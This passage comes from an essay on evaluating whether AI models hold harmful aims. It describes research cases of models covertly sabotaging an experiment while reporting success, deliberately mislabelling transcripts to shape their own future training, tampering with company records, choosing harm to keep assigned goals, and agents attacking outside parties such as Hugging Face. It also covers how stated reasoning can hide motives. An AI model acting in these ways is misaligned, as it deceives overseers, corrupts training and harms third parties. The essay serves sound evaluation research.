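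Lynch and colleagues nevertheless find it striking that the model most prone to covert sabotage also suspected a test most often. They can't rule out that it saw the scenario as staged even in runs where it didn't mention this. The runs with and without such a mention may also have differed in other ways, because the researchers didn't assign runs to the two groups but sorted them by what the model wrote.

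It is therefore better to vary the realism deliberately. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, reran the 2025 blackmail scenario and found that telling the model the scene was real made no clear difference. The harmful behaviour appeared in 13 of 120 runs without that statement, and in 8, 13 and 20 of 120 runs with it, depending on how they presented it. None of these three counts differs from 13 by more than chance could explain.

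Sutradhar and Roger worked with small models, which they say often act as if everything in the prompt is true, so assuring them that the scene is real may make little difference. Larger models may be harder to convince.

A model can also go along with a statement without believing it. Sutradhar and Roger put false facts in a prompt for Qwen3-8B and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in its internal activity. The average was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones, so the model seemed to distinguish the two even when its answer went along with the prompt. They then trained it on documents that treated the false statements placed before them as true. After this training, the average was only 0.013 for false facts the model had never seen.

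A method like this might eventually help evaluators stage a convincing test. But Sutradhar and Roger measured only behaviour when the facts concerned the model's own situation, including whether it is in a test, and they make no claim about what the model believes in those cases.

Obvious tests would understate the danger of a model that did more harm in scenes it took to be real, and overstate the danger of one that did less. An evaluator can't tell which error is more likely without knowing whether the model took the scene to be real.

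### Raising the cost of the harmful choice

A person who intends something usually gives up other things for it. In the warehouse case, an evaluator could make buying the weapon use up the money the agent needs for the user's other errands, and see whether the agent still places the order.

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) measured a related trade-off in one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms to make 252 conflicts, with stakes ranging from short delays to 100 deaths. In each conflict, the model could keep its assigned goal only by causing the harm.

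They also asked the model to compare the goals with one another, and the harms with one another, which let them place each goal on a scale of importance and each harm on a scale of severity. The two scales predict its choices fairly well:

log odds of choosing the harm ≈ a + b × importance of the goal − c × severity of the harm

The constants a, b and c are fitted to the data. On conflicts not used in the fitting, the formula explained 56 percent of the variation, compared with 23 percent for importance alone and 30 percent for severity alone.

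The model backed away as the harm got worse, which it would have had no reason to do if it pursued harm for its own sake. Its harmful choices therefore look like the result of weighing an assigned goal against the damage. This is only partly reassuring, because anyone who writes an important enough goal into the instructions can push the model towards harm.

Lynch and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which nobody assigned the aim. They gave models transcripts in which a version of Claude had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with political surveillance. The models had to label whether Claude had followed the order, and the right answer was always "no". One version of the prompt added that the developer would use transcripts labelled "no" to train future models not to refuse such orders.

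With that addition, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of 90 attempts. When the prompt said instead that the developer would use the transcripts labelled "yes" to discourage that behaviour, the rate fell to 16.7 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4 to 3.3 percent. The transcripts and their correct labels were the same in both cases, so the stated consequence must have changed the models' answers.

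This is better evidence than the blackmail experiment of an aim that comes from training. The aim was arguably good, but the false labels would have misled the developer.

Lynch and colleagues also let the models decline to label a transcript. Mythos Preview then gave a wrong label in only 4.4 percent of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 still did so in 26.7 percent. The option to decline honestly mostly overrode Mythos Preview's preference, but it overrode Sonnet's less reliably.

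Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels in the original version. GPT-5.5 gave them in 11.1 percent of attempts. But the researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and other models might also give wrong labels for causes that matter more in their training.

An evaluator could use the same design to look for a violent aim by checking whether the agent in the warehouse case orders the weapon less often when doing so could no longer hurt the supervisor.

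### From words to tool calls

Jaipersaud and Creager found that a model chose harm more often when it had to act than when it only said what it would do. They rewrote 94 of their conflicts as short stories and asked the model what it would do next. It chose the harm in 47.8 percent of replies when it answered in a sentence, and in 73.8 percent when it had to act by calling one of five simulated tools. They don't establish why, but an evaluator who only reads what a model writes may underestimate how often it will act harmfully.

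In a simpler version, the model first chose between harm and refusal with a single letter, then acted. It carried out the harmful action about 98 percent of the time after a harmful choice and about 3 percent of the time after a refusal. The researchers inserted some of the choices, so the model was partly just being consistent with the transcript. That is a reason to check an agent's earlier messages before blaming the model for its next step.

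The rate fell when the task became more like an agent's real work. Jaipersaud and Creager put the same 94 conflicts into a simulated mailbox:

| What the model had to do | Runs ending in harm |
|---|---|
| Act on a prompt stating that the harm was the only way to keep the goal | 45.3% |
| Work that out from messages already open | 25.4% |
| Find the messages first | 2.8% |

The 2.8 percent rate of harm is low partly because the model never reached a decision either way in 84 percent of the runs. Of the runs in which it did, roughly one in six ended in harm. A more capable model might reach a decision much more often, and we can't predict from the low overall rate what it would decide.

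A single run with tools can also mislead. In another scenario by Lynch and colleagues, a company founder wants to hide a payment to himself. GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. In one run it refused to send a misleading notice, and in another it warned the investors after the founder told it to stop. Someone who saw only one of these runs might call GPT-5.5 an accomplice, a cautious assistant or an informer.

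Ten of the twelve models in the research-agent scenario never interfered covertly. But each was run only 20 times, so the true rate of covert interference for any one of them could still be as high as about 14 percent.

Agents have also acted against people outside experiments. According to Lynch and colleagues, after a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an agent's code, the agent published an article attacking him to make him change his mind. But we can't tell from one incident whether the hostility came from the model, from its owner's instructions or from how the exchange developed.

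### What stated reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning can appear to show harmful intent. In one run of the research-agent scenario, Gemini wrote that cancelling the experiment would alert the team and concluded that it should "intervene subtly". It then interfered and reported a routine success. Because its actions matched its reasoning, this was probably not an ordinary mistake.

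But a model's stated reasoning often leaves out what determined its answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a question. The models frequently switched to that answer, but in only 20 to 30 percent of cases did they mention relying on the hint in their reasoning. An evaluator therefore can't rule out that a model has a harmful aim, or has recognised a test, just because its reasoning doesn't mention it.

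Training can make a model's reasoning less informative. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for acting on a false fact without mentioning, even in its reasoning, that the fact came from the prompt. The model then mentioned the prompt less often, but the researchers acknowledge that it may only have learned to leave the words out. Penalising hostile reasoning carries the same risk, because the model could stop writing hostile words without changing its behaviour.

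Inferring a harmful aim from a sinister paragraph can also be a mistake. A model may write one because its prompt resembles a story about a rogue machine, and then do what the user asked.

Stated reasoning is most useful when it leads to a prediction that an evaluator can test. In the labelling experiment, some Claude models reasoned that a truthful label would train future models to obey harmful orders. If that was why they gave wrong labels, reversing the consequence should have removed most of the wrong labels, and it did. That change in behaviour is stronger evidence of their motive than the reasoning they wrote.

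### The comparison with ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that research on models' hidden aims risks repeating the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. A gorilla called Koko learned more than 1,000 signs, and a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers wrote down the most impressive of such moments and took them as evidence of language.

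The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and systematically analysed his chimpanzee Nim's exchanges with trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and consisted entirely of requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

Summerfield and colleagues see four similar weaknesses in studies of AI models. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often leave out proper control conditions, don't say clearly what would count as evidence of an aim, and describe the results in language that assumes the models have beliefs and desires.

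One of their examples is a story from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4. The model supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that keeps out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

They also propose a mundane control. If a model told both to finish its work and to shut down sometimes keeps working, researchers should test what happens when they tell a model to recommend one dessert but also inform it that another is better. If its choices are just as inconsistent, the first result may only show that models handle conflicting instructions inconsistently, a less alarming explanation than a wish to survive.

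Defenders of these experiments can reply that the aim was to show what is possible. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who said the point of the blackmail exercise was to have results "visceral enough to land with people" when described to policymakers. One case is enough to show that something can happen, but a scenario built to be vivid is a poor basis for estimating what a model does in ordinary use. Those who offer this defence therefore partly concede the criticism.

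Summerfield and colleagues make a related point about a tennis player who calls a good serve out. Spectators can't tell from one bad call whether the player is cheating or made a mistake. They would need to see whether the player keeps making bad calls.

They also consider the objection that a model capable of deception is dangerous whether or not it tends to deceive. They accept that such a model poses some risk, but think the risk is much smaller if the model is fully compliant, because people can tell it what to do. That holds when the people in charge mean well, but in the warehouse case the person giving the orders may intend harm.

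Another objection is that the stakes are high enough to justify acting on weak evidence. Summerfield and colleagues reply that researchers will lose credibility unless they judge the evidence regardless of how much they fear the outcome. The two positions can be reconciled, since a company can restrict an agent on weak evidence while admitting that the evidence is weak.

They concede that the comparison with apes fails in one respect. Unlike chimpanzees, models improve every few months, so researchers who wait to include every control may publish a warning too late to be useful.

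More recent experiments have answered part of the criticism. Lynch and colleagues publish their transcripts and report how often each behaviour occurred, with margins of error. Their labelling experiment also has the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. But they found their scenarios by searching for failures, and they adjusted some of them using particular models, so their rates don't predict everyday behaviour or rank the models fairly.

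### Aims that grow out of a long task

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test they were taking was scored.

If METR is right, the agents attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of an aim that grew out of their assigned task and lasted through the attack, and they needed no hostility towards the company. This kind of harmful aim might never show up in a short chat, because it forms only when an agent has a long task and some reason to look for a way round it. It can do serious damage even if it doesn't outlast the task.

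An evaluator could check such an explanation by giving the agents the scoring rules at the start. If the agents then stopped attacking outside systems, that would support METR's reading. If they continued, the evaluator would have to look for another motive, and would want to test whether it also appeared in unrelated tasks.

Long tasks are slow and expensive to repeat, so evaluators will usually have few runs to judge from. If they see no attack in 30 runs of a task, the true attack rate for that task could still be about 10 percent.
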